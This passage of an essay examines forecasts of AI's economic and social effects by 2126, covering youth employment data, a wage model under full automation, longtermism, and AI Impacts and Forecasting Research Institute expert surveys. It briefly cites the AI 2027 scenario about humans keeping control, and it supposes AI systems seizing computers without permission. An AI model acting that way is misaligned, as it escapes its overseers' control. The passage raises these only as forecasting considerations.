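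The two studies measure different things, since a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current employees. This only partly reconciles their results, because the Danish researchers also found no effect on workplaces as a whole, where a large cut in hiring should reduce total hours. Denmark may differ from the United States, or AI may explain less of the American gap than the timing suggests.

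### Why these figures don't extend to 2126

The American gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This trend is a poor basis for forecasting decades ahead, partly because the group of workers that machines displace keeps changing. If the gap kept growing at the same pace, it would reach 100% in about 2045, and firms would employ nobody aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations.

Frey and Osborne's history of technology gives examples of how machines have displaced different workers in different periods. In the nineteenth century, machines mostly replaced skilled craftsmen and created jobs for unskilled workers. Two men in one workshop needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough, in 11 operations. A factory split the work into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough. In the late twentieth century, computers mainly displaced people in routine, middle-income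 jobs. Now entry-level office workers seem to be the ones at risk. A forecast that assumed the same kinds of workers would lose their jobs in the next period would have been wrong.

The effect of automating part of a job is also a poor guide to the effect of automating all of it. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the work a bookkeeper does for each client. The firm can keep all its bookkeepers if lower prices bring in two and a half times as many clients. At 90%, it needs ten times as many. At 100%, it needs no bookkeepers, however many clients it has. Employment could hold steady or even grow through most of this process and then collapse near the end, so decades of reassuring job figures wouldn't rule out a collapse.

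Keynes's definition also depends on how fast new work appears, which current studies hardly measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of AI use cover existing tasks and capture only part of the work that new products and services create. Humlum and Vestergaard did find new tasks in Danish workplaces, such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. Such tasks may matter little over three years, but they could employ most people over a century, as long as people remain better or cheaper than machines at some of them.

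### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists who doubt that machines will leave people without work often cite comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is scarce, and an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. If anyone could make a copy of the surgeon for ten dollars an hour, typing would no longer take her away from surgery, and no one would pay the secretary more than a copy would cost for the same typing.

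A small economic model shows when this begins to matter for everyone. Frey and Osborne describe the economy's output, Q, with this formula:

Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × H^β

L is human labour in tasks that machines can do, C is machine labour in the same tasks, and H is human labour in tasks that only people can do. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the human-only work. Because the formula adds L and C, employers treat them as interchangeable and pay a person no more than the equivalent machine costs.

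If β is one half, the wage in automatable work halves each time the cost of machines halves, but firms buy so many more machines that the wage in human-only work doubles. Workers who can move into human-only work therefore gain from automation, which is the simplest form of the hopeful view of new work.

Full automation means that no human-only work remains. The formula can represent this by replacing H with something scarce that isn't labour, such as land (R):

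Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × R^β

Now everyone works in L. When the cost of machines halves, total output and land rents double, and every wage falls by half. If a machine that matches a human worker costs ten dollars an hour and its cost falls by 5% a year, no one can earn more than about 77 cents an hour after fifty years. People can still find work at that wage, as comparative advantage suggests, but the pay may not cover their food.

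The key assumption is that machines can replace people in every task and that firms can get as many machines as they want at a falling price. A shortage of energy or chips could stop the price falling and hold wages up. Customers might also keep paying for human teachers, priests or athletes, in which case some human-only work would survive and its pay would rise. The surveys' definition of full automation of labour excludes such work, so labour could be fully automated by that definition without wages matching the second formula.

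Low wages also don't necessarily mean low incomes. The model doesn't specify who owns the land and the machines, and people who owned a share of them, or received one through taxes, could be far richer than workers today.

### Statistics that would bear on the long run

The two versions of the model differ most clearly in labour's share of income, the part of national income that people earn by working. That share can't fall below β while some work can only be done by people, but under full automation it approaches zero as machines get cheaper. A fall that continued for decades across many countries would be evidence for the full-automation version. It would be much better evidence than a bad year for young job seekers, which a recession could equally cause.

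Even a decades-long setback for workers could mislead a forecaster about the long run. According to one estimate that Frey and Osborne cite, British real wages stagnated through the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. A forecaster in 1850 might have concluded that workers would never benefit from machines, but wages then began to rise in line with productivity. Another estimate shows real wages nearly doubling between 1820 and 1850, and historians still disagree about whether wages stagnated in this period.

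Statistics on tasks would be more direct evidence than employment counts by occupation, which can hide the disappearance of a whole category of tasks, such as translation or auditing, because people may keep their job titles while doing something else. The disappearance of one category proves little, since machines have taken over many kinds of work before. Measuring how long people keep the replacement tasks would be more informative. If overseeing AI provides work for forty years, people are still moving into new work as they did in the past. But if machines take over that task within five years, and the next new task within two, people are running out of work that only they can do.

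The pay of new hires could give an earlier signal. In both versions of the model, people who compete directly with machines earn only what the machines cost. Employers seldom cut the wages of existing staff, but they can offer newcomers less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure to AI and the real starting pay of young workers up to June 2026, though their figures leave out bonuses and shares.

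## Reasons for and against looking a century ahead

Game victories and payroll records are weak evidence about AI in 2126, so a forecaster could reasonably look only ten or twenty years ahead. Advocates of a longer view argue that AI's largest effects may come late and last a long time, and that laws and safety research take decades to develop. They add that news coverage hides slow trends and that people tend to underestimate long-run change. Each of these arguments faces a serious objection, and some support a horizon much longer or shorter than a century.

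### Effects that come late and last

The most ambitious argument comes from longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in general terms, while Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord concentrate on risks that could destroy civilisation. The first premise is that the future could contain vastly more people than the present. Tarsney (2020) notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that humanity could survive for some 500 million years even if it died out once the Sun made the Earth too hot. The second premise is that some choices made today could change how those future people live. If both premises are true, the distant effects of those choices matter more than the immediate ones.

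A modest version of this argument is enough to support looking a century ahead. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, some 13 billion people will be born before 2126, compared with about 8 billion alive now. If AI's effects last, most of the people who will live with them over the next hundred years haven't been born yet.

The usual objection is that nobody can tell which present actions would help. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that no rational person would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Moore's limit would still allow forecasts for 2126, but his reason, that people know too little about causes and effects, also applies to much shorter forecasts.

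Tarsney adds that an accurate forecast can still be useless. He can confidently predict that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars, but nobody can do anything about it. To guide a decision, a forecast has to compare the futures that follow from different choices, in some respect that people care about. Very few forecasts of AI in 2126 do this.

### Whether influence washes out

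Even an action that works may stop mattering. Suppose a treaty in 2030 requires outside inspectors in every AI laboratory. A later government might abandon the treaty, or an accident might lead every country to impose inspections anyway. After either event, it would no longer matter whether countries had signed the treaty. Tarsney calls such developments "exogenous nullifying events". His own examples are catastrophes that destroy a civilisation and the rise of a new civilisation where an old one had died out.

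If these events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that an action's effect survives for t years is

S = e^(−rt)

This is almost the same as multiplying 1 − r by itself t times, but it treats time as continuous. At a rate of 1% a year, the effect has a 37% chance of surviving a century. The chance is 90% at a rate of 0.1% and less than 1% at a rate of 5%. These figures only illustrate the formula, because Tarsney starts counting a thousand years from now.

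The formula also implies a limit on how much good an action can do. If an action raises the probability of a good state of the world by p, and that state is worth v a year, the expected benefit over an endless future is p × v ÷ r. When r is 1% a year, this equals a hundred years of full benefit, and the total can't exceed that however long humanity survives.

Uncertainty about r makes influence last longer on average than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average rate, 1.05%, would leave 12% of the effect after two hundred years. But the lower rate would leave 82% and the higher rate 2%, for an average of 42%. Almost all of that remaining influence comes from the possibility that the rate is low.

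Tarsney used the model to compare spending a million dollars on helping poor people now with spending it on slightly reducing the risk that humanity dies out. For the second option, he cautiously assumed that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that whole time. He also assumed that a million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour.

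Thornley's *Summary* gives the results of a later version, in which the money for poor people goes to public health programmes. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, reducing the risk of extinction does more expected good than these programmes as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which Tarsney considers hard to achieve. With less cautious assumptions about how much the money achieves and how much value a future Earth would hold, the Earth-only threshold rises to 0.006 a year, or one event every 167 years.

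Tarsney concludes that the objection is serious but does not defeat longtermism. He assumes that people should add up everyone's welfare, assign exact probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected value. On those assumptions, longtermism holds because even a tiny chance of a huge, stable civilisation outweighs everything else. The case is much weaker for anyone unwilling to let one-in-a-million possibilities decide the matter. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues on related grounds that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its advocates suppose.

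The objection that effects wash out over time is much weaker for planning a hundred years ahead than for planning a million. If the chance of an effect disappearing is 0.006 a year, it has a 55% chance of lasting a century. But the possible benefits are also far smaller over a century, so the case for planning can't rely on huge numbers of future people to make up for poor odds. Nobody has measured this rate for AI policy, and ordinary regulations may well disappear at 5% a year. The rate would be close to zero if AI produced lock-in, a state of the world that keeps itself in place once reached.

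### Preparation and the overpopulation of Mars

A more practical argument is that preparation takes a long time. Laws, regulators and research fields can take decades to mature, and dangerous AI might arrive with little warning, so the work has to begin before anyone knows the date. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made this case in The Independent in 2014. They imagined an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and pointed out that nobody would think it sensible just to wait. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a century-long programme at Stanford whose topics include liability law and the loss of control over AI.

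A Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of AGI at roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On those figures, if adequate safeguards take 24 years to build, work that began today would have about a 40% chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay would add a little over one percentage point.

The best-known reply is from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed on Mars, so nobody knows what overpopulation there would look like or how to start solving it, and people who try are neglecting existing problems.

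The history of game-playing programs partly supports the objection that early work may be wasted on methods that are later replaced. A researcher who set out in 1997 to make Deep Blue's successors safe would probably have studied hand-written formulas for judging positions. AlphaGo learned its judgement from data, so much of that work would have been wasted. The objection applies less to institutions, because liability rules, inspection powers and trained regulators can be useful whichever technical method succeeds.

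Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Unlike overcrowding on Mars, AGI is a goal that companies are deliberately pursuing.

Ng's comparison also relies on a long-range forecast that dangerous AI is about as remote as overcrowding on Mars. In 2017 Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science, wrote for Project Syndicate that AGI was "certainly not in our foreseeable future". Nine years later, executives were arguing about whether it had arrived. They may be wrong, but people who dismiss a problem as too distant need evidence about timing as much as those who worry about it.

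The need for time to prepare justifies looking only as far ahead as preparation takes. Preparing most laws and institutions probably takes thirty or forty years, so this argument doesn't by itself support forecasts for 2126.

### Slow trends and Amara's law

News is a poor guide to slow change. *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), by Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, argued that an event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue of a newspaper and the next. By that reasoning, a match between a machine and a champion is more likely to be reported than a forty-year change in how people divide work with machines. Readers who form their expectations from headlines will therefore see many separate events and few trends.

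But following a slow trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A forecaster in 1930 who extended the past century's fall in American working hours would have expected a 25-hour week by 2030, but the decline largely stopped around 1970. Readers can also correct for the bias of news by consulting statistics from the past century, without predicting the next one.

Many people cite Amara's law as a reason to look far ahead. It holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978 but names no document. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that it isn't clear when or in what context Amara said it, and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s.

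The idea was in circulation by 1965, when the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates used two years and ten years in 1996, according to WIST (2023). So Amara probably gave his name to an existing saying. The versions with numbers cover at most ten years, so they are irrelevant to a forecast for 2126. Amara's own version gives no numbers, so its defenders can wait to see what happens before deciding where the short run ends.

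Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the pattern to two biases. Excited people overlook both the mundane reasons why a technology has little immediate impact and the way its consequences compound. Steady growth illustrates the second bias. At 3% a year, something is 34% larger after ten years, close to the 30% that simple addition gives. After a hundred years it is 19 times as large, whereas simple addition gives only 4 times.

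Ignoring compounding can make people underestimate how much a quantity will grow in the long run. It can also make them overestimate the chance that an event will happen at least once, as when they add up its yearly chances.

The historical evidence is mixed too. The ten-year forecast for chess was too early and the hundred-year forecast for Go was too late, as Amara's law predicts. Keynes's hundred-year forecast fits the law badly, since he was about right on income and greatly overestimated the change in working hours. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered likely by the end of the century. About 45% came about, according to Open Philanthropy, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95%. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge easily, and such a list leaves out innovations that nobody thought of.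 Still, these experts overestimated change over more than thirty years, so a forecaster shouldn't raise a long-run estimate merely because of Amara's law.

### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

Some critics consider the long view harmful as well as unreliable. They argue that speculation about machines that might end humanity takes limited public attention, research money and legislators' time away from people whom AI is harming now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics also suspect that such talk benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their current products do.

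Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this charge that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some people read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

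Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point increase could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

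One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the same correction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Across all the groups, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

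The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, and much of the charge concerns years of coverage and the priorities of governments and funders. A legislature with time for one AI bill still has to choose which danger to address, whatever its voters think. The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats the finding as an example of a general rule that concern about one danger of AI tends to add to concern about others. That seems plausible for public opinion, but less so for a fixed budget.

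Warnings about extinction have also failed to produce a lasting public movement, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The team, drawn partly from campaign groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. People who want the public to support long-term safeguards may therefore do better by talking about immediate harms.

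### Is a century too long?

Some people who take advanced AI seriously think a hundred-year horizon is a mistake because the decisive events will happen this decade. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems take over AI research, progress accelerates, and a choice made in late 2027 largely determines whether humans keep control. If that is right, anyone thinking about 2126 should study the next few years, because later generations will have little left to decide.

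Anyone who claims that events in 2027 will settle the century is making a forecast about the whole century. For the claim to be true, a powerful system must appear soon and the resulting arrangement must last through every later war, invention and change of mind. A forecaster might see a 30% chance of decisive events by 2030 and, if they occur, a 50% chance that their outcome lasts until 2126. Her estimate that this decade settles the matter would then be 15%, which is high enough to justify urgent work now but leaves an 85% chance that the outcome depends on later developments.

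Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make nearly the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They too separate capability from adoption, and they argue that safety rules, the need to test products in real conditions, and the habits of large organisations limit the speed of adoption. They therefore expect AI's economic and social effects to spread over decades, however fast AI research advances.

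On this view, a long-range forecaster should spend less time guessing when machines will reach some level of ability and more time studying adoption. Useful questions include who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake in a hospital, how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool, and which tasks people keep to supervise machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure and don't depend on knowing what will happen.

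The main disagreement is whether AI needs society's cooperation to change the world. Electricity changed factories only after owners and engineers rewired them. An AI system that could run companies, design its own successors or seize computers without permission might not depend on people in this way. If such systems are possible and people fail to contain them, past rates of technology adoption will be a poor guide. Those rates remain the best evidence available if AI continues to work mainly through firms and governments that decide when to use it.

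Employment data can't yet settle whether AI's effects are slow or fast. The Danish study found no effect on earnings, which is consistent with slow effects. But the employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI would be a fast effect if AI caused it.

A century would be a more useful horizon if AI spread slowly. Few of its effects would be visible by 2035, but most would be by 2126 unless the capability itself arrived very late.

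### Separate questions in place of near and long term

In many of these disputes, people divide AI's problems into near-term ones, such as biased hiring software, and long-term ones, such as extinction. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that the division makes two groups of researchers look like rivals when much of their work overlaps.

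In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four questions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: whether a problem involves today's AI systems or much more advanced ones (capability), whether its consequences are immediate or far in the future (impact), how well people understand it (certainty), and whether its consequences would be ordinary in scale or catastrophic (extremity). People who call a problem "long-term" often mean that it involves advanced systems, lies far off, is speculative and would be catastrophic, all at once.

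Current AI could have extreme consequences that reach into the next century. For example, a government could use existing face recognition, which is fairly well understood, to suppress opposition, and the resulting regime might last for generations. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a related possibility, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In that case, work on present harms would also reduce a distant risk.

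In their experiments on distraction, Hoes and Gilardi compared extreme risks with ordinary ones and asked about likelihood only over the next ten years. Their results therefore concern how people react to severity and leave open whether forecasts about 2126 draw attention away from the present.

A forecaster who asks the four questions separately can also see which parts of a claim about 2126 need a long-range prediction. In the face-recognition example, she can study the technology and its use today, and has to forecast only the regime's chance of surviving for a century. For a claim about machines that outperform every human worker, she also has to forecast whether machines will gain that ability.

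## What experts say when asked about the long run

Most published forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts runs the largest series of these surveys and has conducted four since 2016. In the 2023 round, researchers gave even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2116, nearly a century ahead. That is 69 years later than their date for machines that can do every task, although the two events are nearly the same. Part of the difference comes from how the survey team turned researchers' answers into dates.

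### From an invitation to a date

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a trial, people offered $50 replied much more often than those offered nothing, so the team offered it to everyone. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 replied, or 15%. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, from only two of those venues. For the newest round, in December 2024, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

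Respondents either name years for given probabilities or give probabilities for set numbers of years. In a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski lists the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
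| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who named years typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while people who gave probabilities typically reached 50% at 40 years. This doubling appears in the raw answers, so later calculations didn't create it. One plausible reason is that anyone naming the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving has to accept that it could happen, whereas someone giving the chance within ten years can write zero.

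Three points don't make a full curve, so Grace and colleagues fitted one to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, in which the chance that the event arrives t years after the survey is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

For each respondent, the team chose the k and θ that minimized the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. When k is 1, the formula gives a constant yearly chance, and when k is larger, it gives one that rises with time.

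A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three points exactly and found they made little difference to the combined result.

The choice of average matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, and the headline date is the year that mean reaches 50%. Suppose three people give 0%, 5% and 100% for 2080. The mean is 35%, but the median is 5%. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Grace's team treats an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so anyone who gives it pulls the mean down for every date in the next century.

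### How the dates have moved

The table shows the median years from all four rounds. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in six years, then came forward by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, little more than a year apart. ChatGPT launched between those two surveys. The forecast date for full automation first moved 28 years later, then moved earlier. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, initially put that year's HLMI date at 2059 and acknowledged that the headline figure was "biasedly not including data" on full automation.

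Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecasts for the far future changed much more than their forecasts for the next decade. The expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for the same chance of full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of slightly more than a third. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

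Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for 15 of the original 18 tasks moved later, but the date for machines that can do every task (HLMI) moved fourteen years earlier. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date by adding up the steps towards it, that date should have moved later too.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported survey answers from 2012 and 2013 that gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. The newest AI Impacts date falls in the same range. But Müller and Bostrom asked different people a differently worded question, so the match doesn't show that expert opinion was steady.

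### The answer that reaches a century ahead

The 2116 date comes in large part from extrapolation. Respondents who gave probabilities did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which is no later than 2073, and fitted curves supplied the probabilities after that. Respondents who named years did answer for the distant future, and their median year for even odds was 2093.

Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The combined curve averages these answers, so a value close to 50% reflects a split between people who are almost sure of opposite things rather than a typical opinion.

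This split also makes the median year unstable. In Adamczewski's calculation, the combined curve for full automation reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. (His method gives a slightly earlier median than 2116.) Between 2051 and 2110 the curve rises by about half a percentage point a year, so a five-point change in average opinion moves the median by around ten years. After 2110 the curve is much flatter, and the same change could move the median by several decades. The fall from 2164 to 2116 may therefore reflect a fairly small change in opinion.

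For a forecast about 2126, the probability of an event by that year is more useful than the median date. The 2023 respondents, on average, gave a slightly more than 50% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by then. For HLMI the figure was above 80%, assuming science continues without major disruption. The 2022 respondents gave full automation by 2126 a less than 50% chance, and the 2024 respondents gave it a higher chance than the 2023 respondents did. These changes seem much less dramatic than a 48-year jump in the median date.

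The assumption about disruption, which only the HLMI question included, doesn't explain the gap well on its own. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2051 and full automation 20%. If disruption were the only difference, this would imply about a 60% chance of disruption by then. By 2110 they gave HLMI 80% and full automation 50%, which would imply a chance of only about 38%, since 80% × 62.5% is 50%. But the chance that science has been disrupted at least once can't fall over time. The explanation would work only if many respondents expected a collapse before 2051 and a recovery afterwards.

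The questions asked beforehand may have had more influence. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and say when machines would be able to do it. They didn't have to do this before the question about tasks. Someone who has just decided that machines won't be able to do a judge's job before 2150 can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations.

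In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected AI to be able to do everything better than people and then go unused for generations. Taken literally, the two dates also mean that machines would do AI research better than people for about seventy years without learning to do the remaining jobs.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that most researchers don't expect this. When Grace and colleagues asked about the period after HLMI, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years. Thirty years after 2047 is 2077, almost four decades before 2116. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than a surgeon and still cost more to use. But few people who expect such machines by 2077 would also expect machines to be unable to do some jobs until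 the next century.

Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. If an area covered 40% of the distance in ten years, it would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because a typical area can reach human level long before the slowest one does.

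The gap most likely exists because few respondents had a date in mind before they opened the survey, and each wording led them to think about different things. Adamczewski treats both questions as versions of one and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This prevents journalists from picking whichever date they like. But 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers, and if the respondents did have different events in mind, it isn't a forecast of either. The range of individual views is more informative. For 2103, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 25% to 100%.

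### The 2026 panel and its conditional date

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median year for AGI was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both medians apply only if most panel members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that condition an 80% chance of being met, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

Asking when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before a deadline, can by itself make the answer look early. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 believes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2116. She then gives it about a 43% chance of arriving before 2100. Half of that 43% falls before about 2058, so the same beliefs give a median of 2116 overall and about 2058 if AGI arrives before 2100.

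The superforecasters' date also doesn't show that they expect AGI sooner than the experts do. If they gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 (an invented figure), their overall chance by 2047 would be 30%, compared with the experts' roughly 40% by 2050.

Some questions also ask experts to predict what panel members will say about AI progress, and the answers can be misread. In an earlier report from the same panel, the institute presented an answer about "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability. According to a correction in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the average expert thought that 23% of panel members would say the world most resembled that scenario. This is a forecast of a vote share, and someone certain of it could also be certain that another scenario would get more votes. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the chance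 of a majority, but it still concerns what a group of people will say.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) criticised the same question for making respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress. Anyone who expected something else had to pick the nearest scenario. The criticism doesn't apply to the AGI dates, which respondents could choose freely.

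Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, forecast much earlier dates. Their median year for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed a slightly later date, October 2032. The question counts a system as general once it passes a fixed set of tests, which is much easier than doing every human job. Users choose which questions to answer, so they probably include many people who already follow AI closely. We can infer little about 2126 from their forecasts, except that most of them expect a system to have passed the tests long before then.

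### Objections to asking experts

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey didn't reply, and those who did may have had unusual views. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The 2023 paper gives some grounds for this. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically have response rates of about 10%, the invitation described the subject only vaguely, and most groups the team could compare replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts and alarmists didn't dominate the sample.

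The survey team thinks researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the team takes its names. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier. When Sacher and colleagues asked people how much of their present job AI could handle by 2030, more than half of Anthropic's employees answered 80% or more, compared with only 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff may know more, since they see systems before the public does, but they also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and a survey can't separate the two influences.

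A more basic complaint is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues accept this and note that experts in many subjects have forecast badly. They reply that researchers know the technology well, and that the average of many rough guesses can be accurate even when most of them are poor. Averaging works when the errors are independent and cancel out, but not when a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction. Asking ten times as many people would therefore not shrink the difference between 20 and 40 years.

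Wording has an even larger effect on estimates of small probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen example odds for other rare events. AI researchers' answers seem to vary less with wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues put three similar questions about human extinction or permanent loss of power to different groups of researchers, and the share who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. For the most general version, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and there is no past case to check them against.

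Sarma and colleagues raise the same problem for AGI forecasts in general, since none of the predicted dates has arrived. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel have a proven record, and their conditional date was only three years from the experts', so the experts' date is less likely to be just a product of poor forecasting habits. But the superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts as distant as 2047.

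Large changes in forecasts between surveys can reflect good or poor judgment by the respondents. People ought to change their minds when a surprising system appears, and the shift from 2022 to 2023 was too large to be chance. Adding four venues did not cause the shift, because authors from the original two gave very similar answers to authors from the added four. Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted toward earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. But it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the people behind the surveys, markets and models had all seen the same new chatbots.

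Forecasters who use everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. If they expect next year's news to raise their probability for 2050, they should raise it now. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the last two rounds. Two rounds are too few to prove that the forecasts are flawed, but researchers would produce this pattern if they kept reacting to the latest systems without allowing for the next ones.

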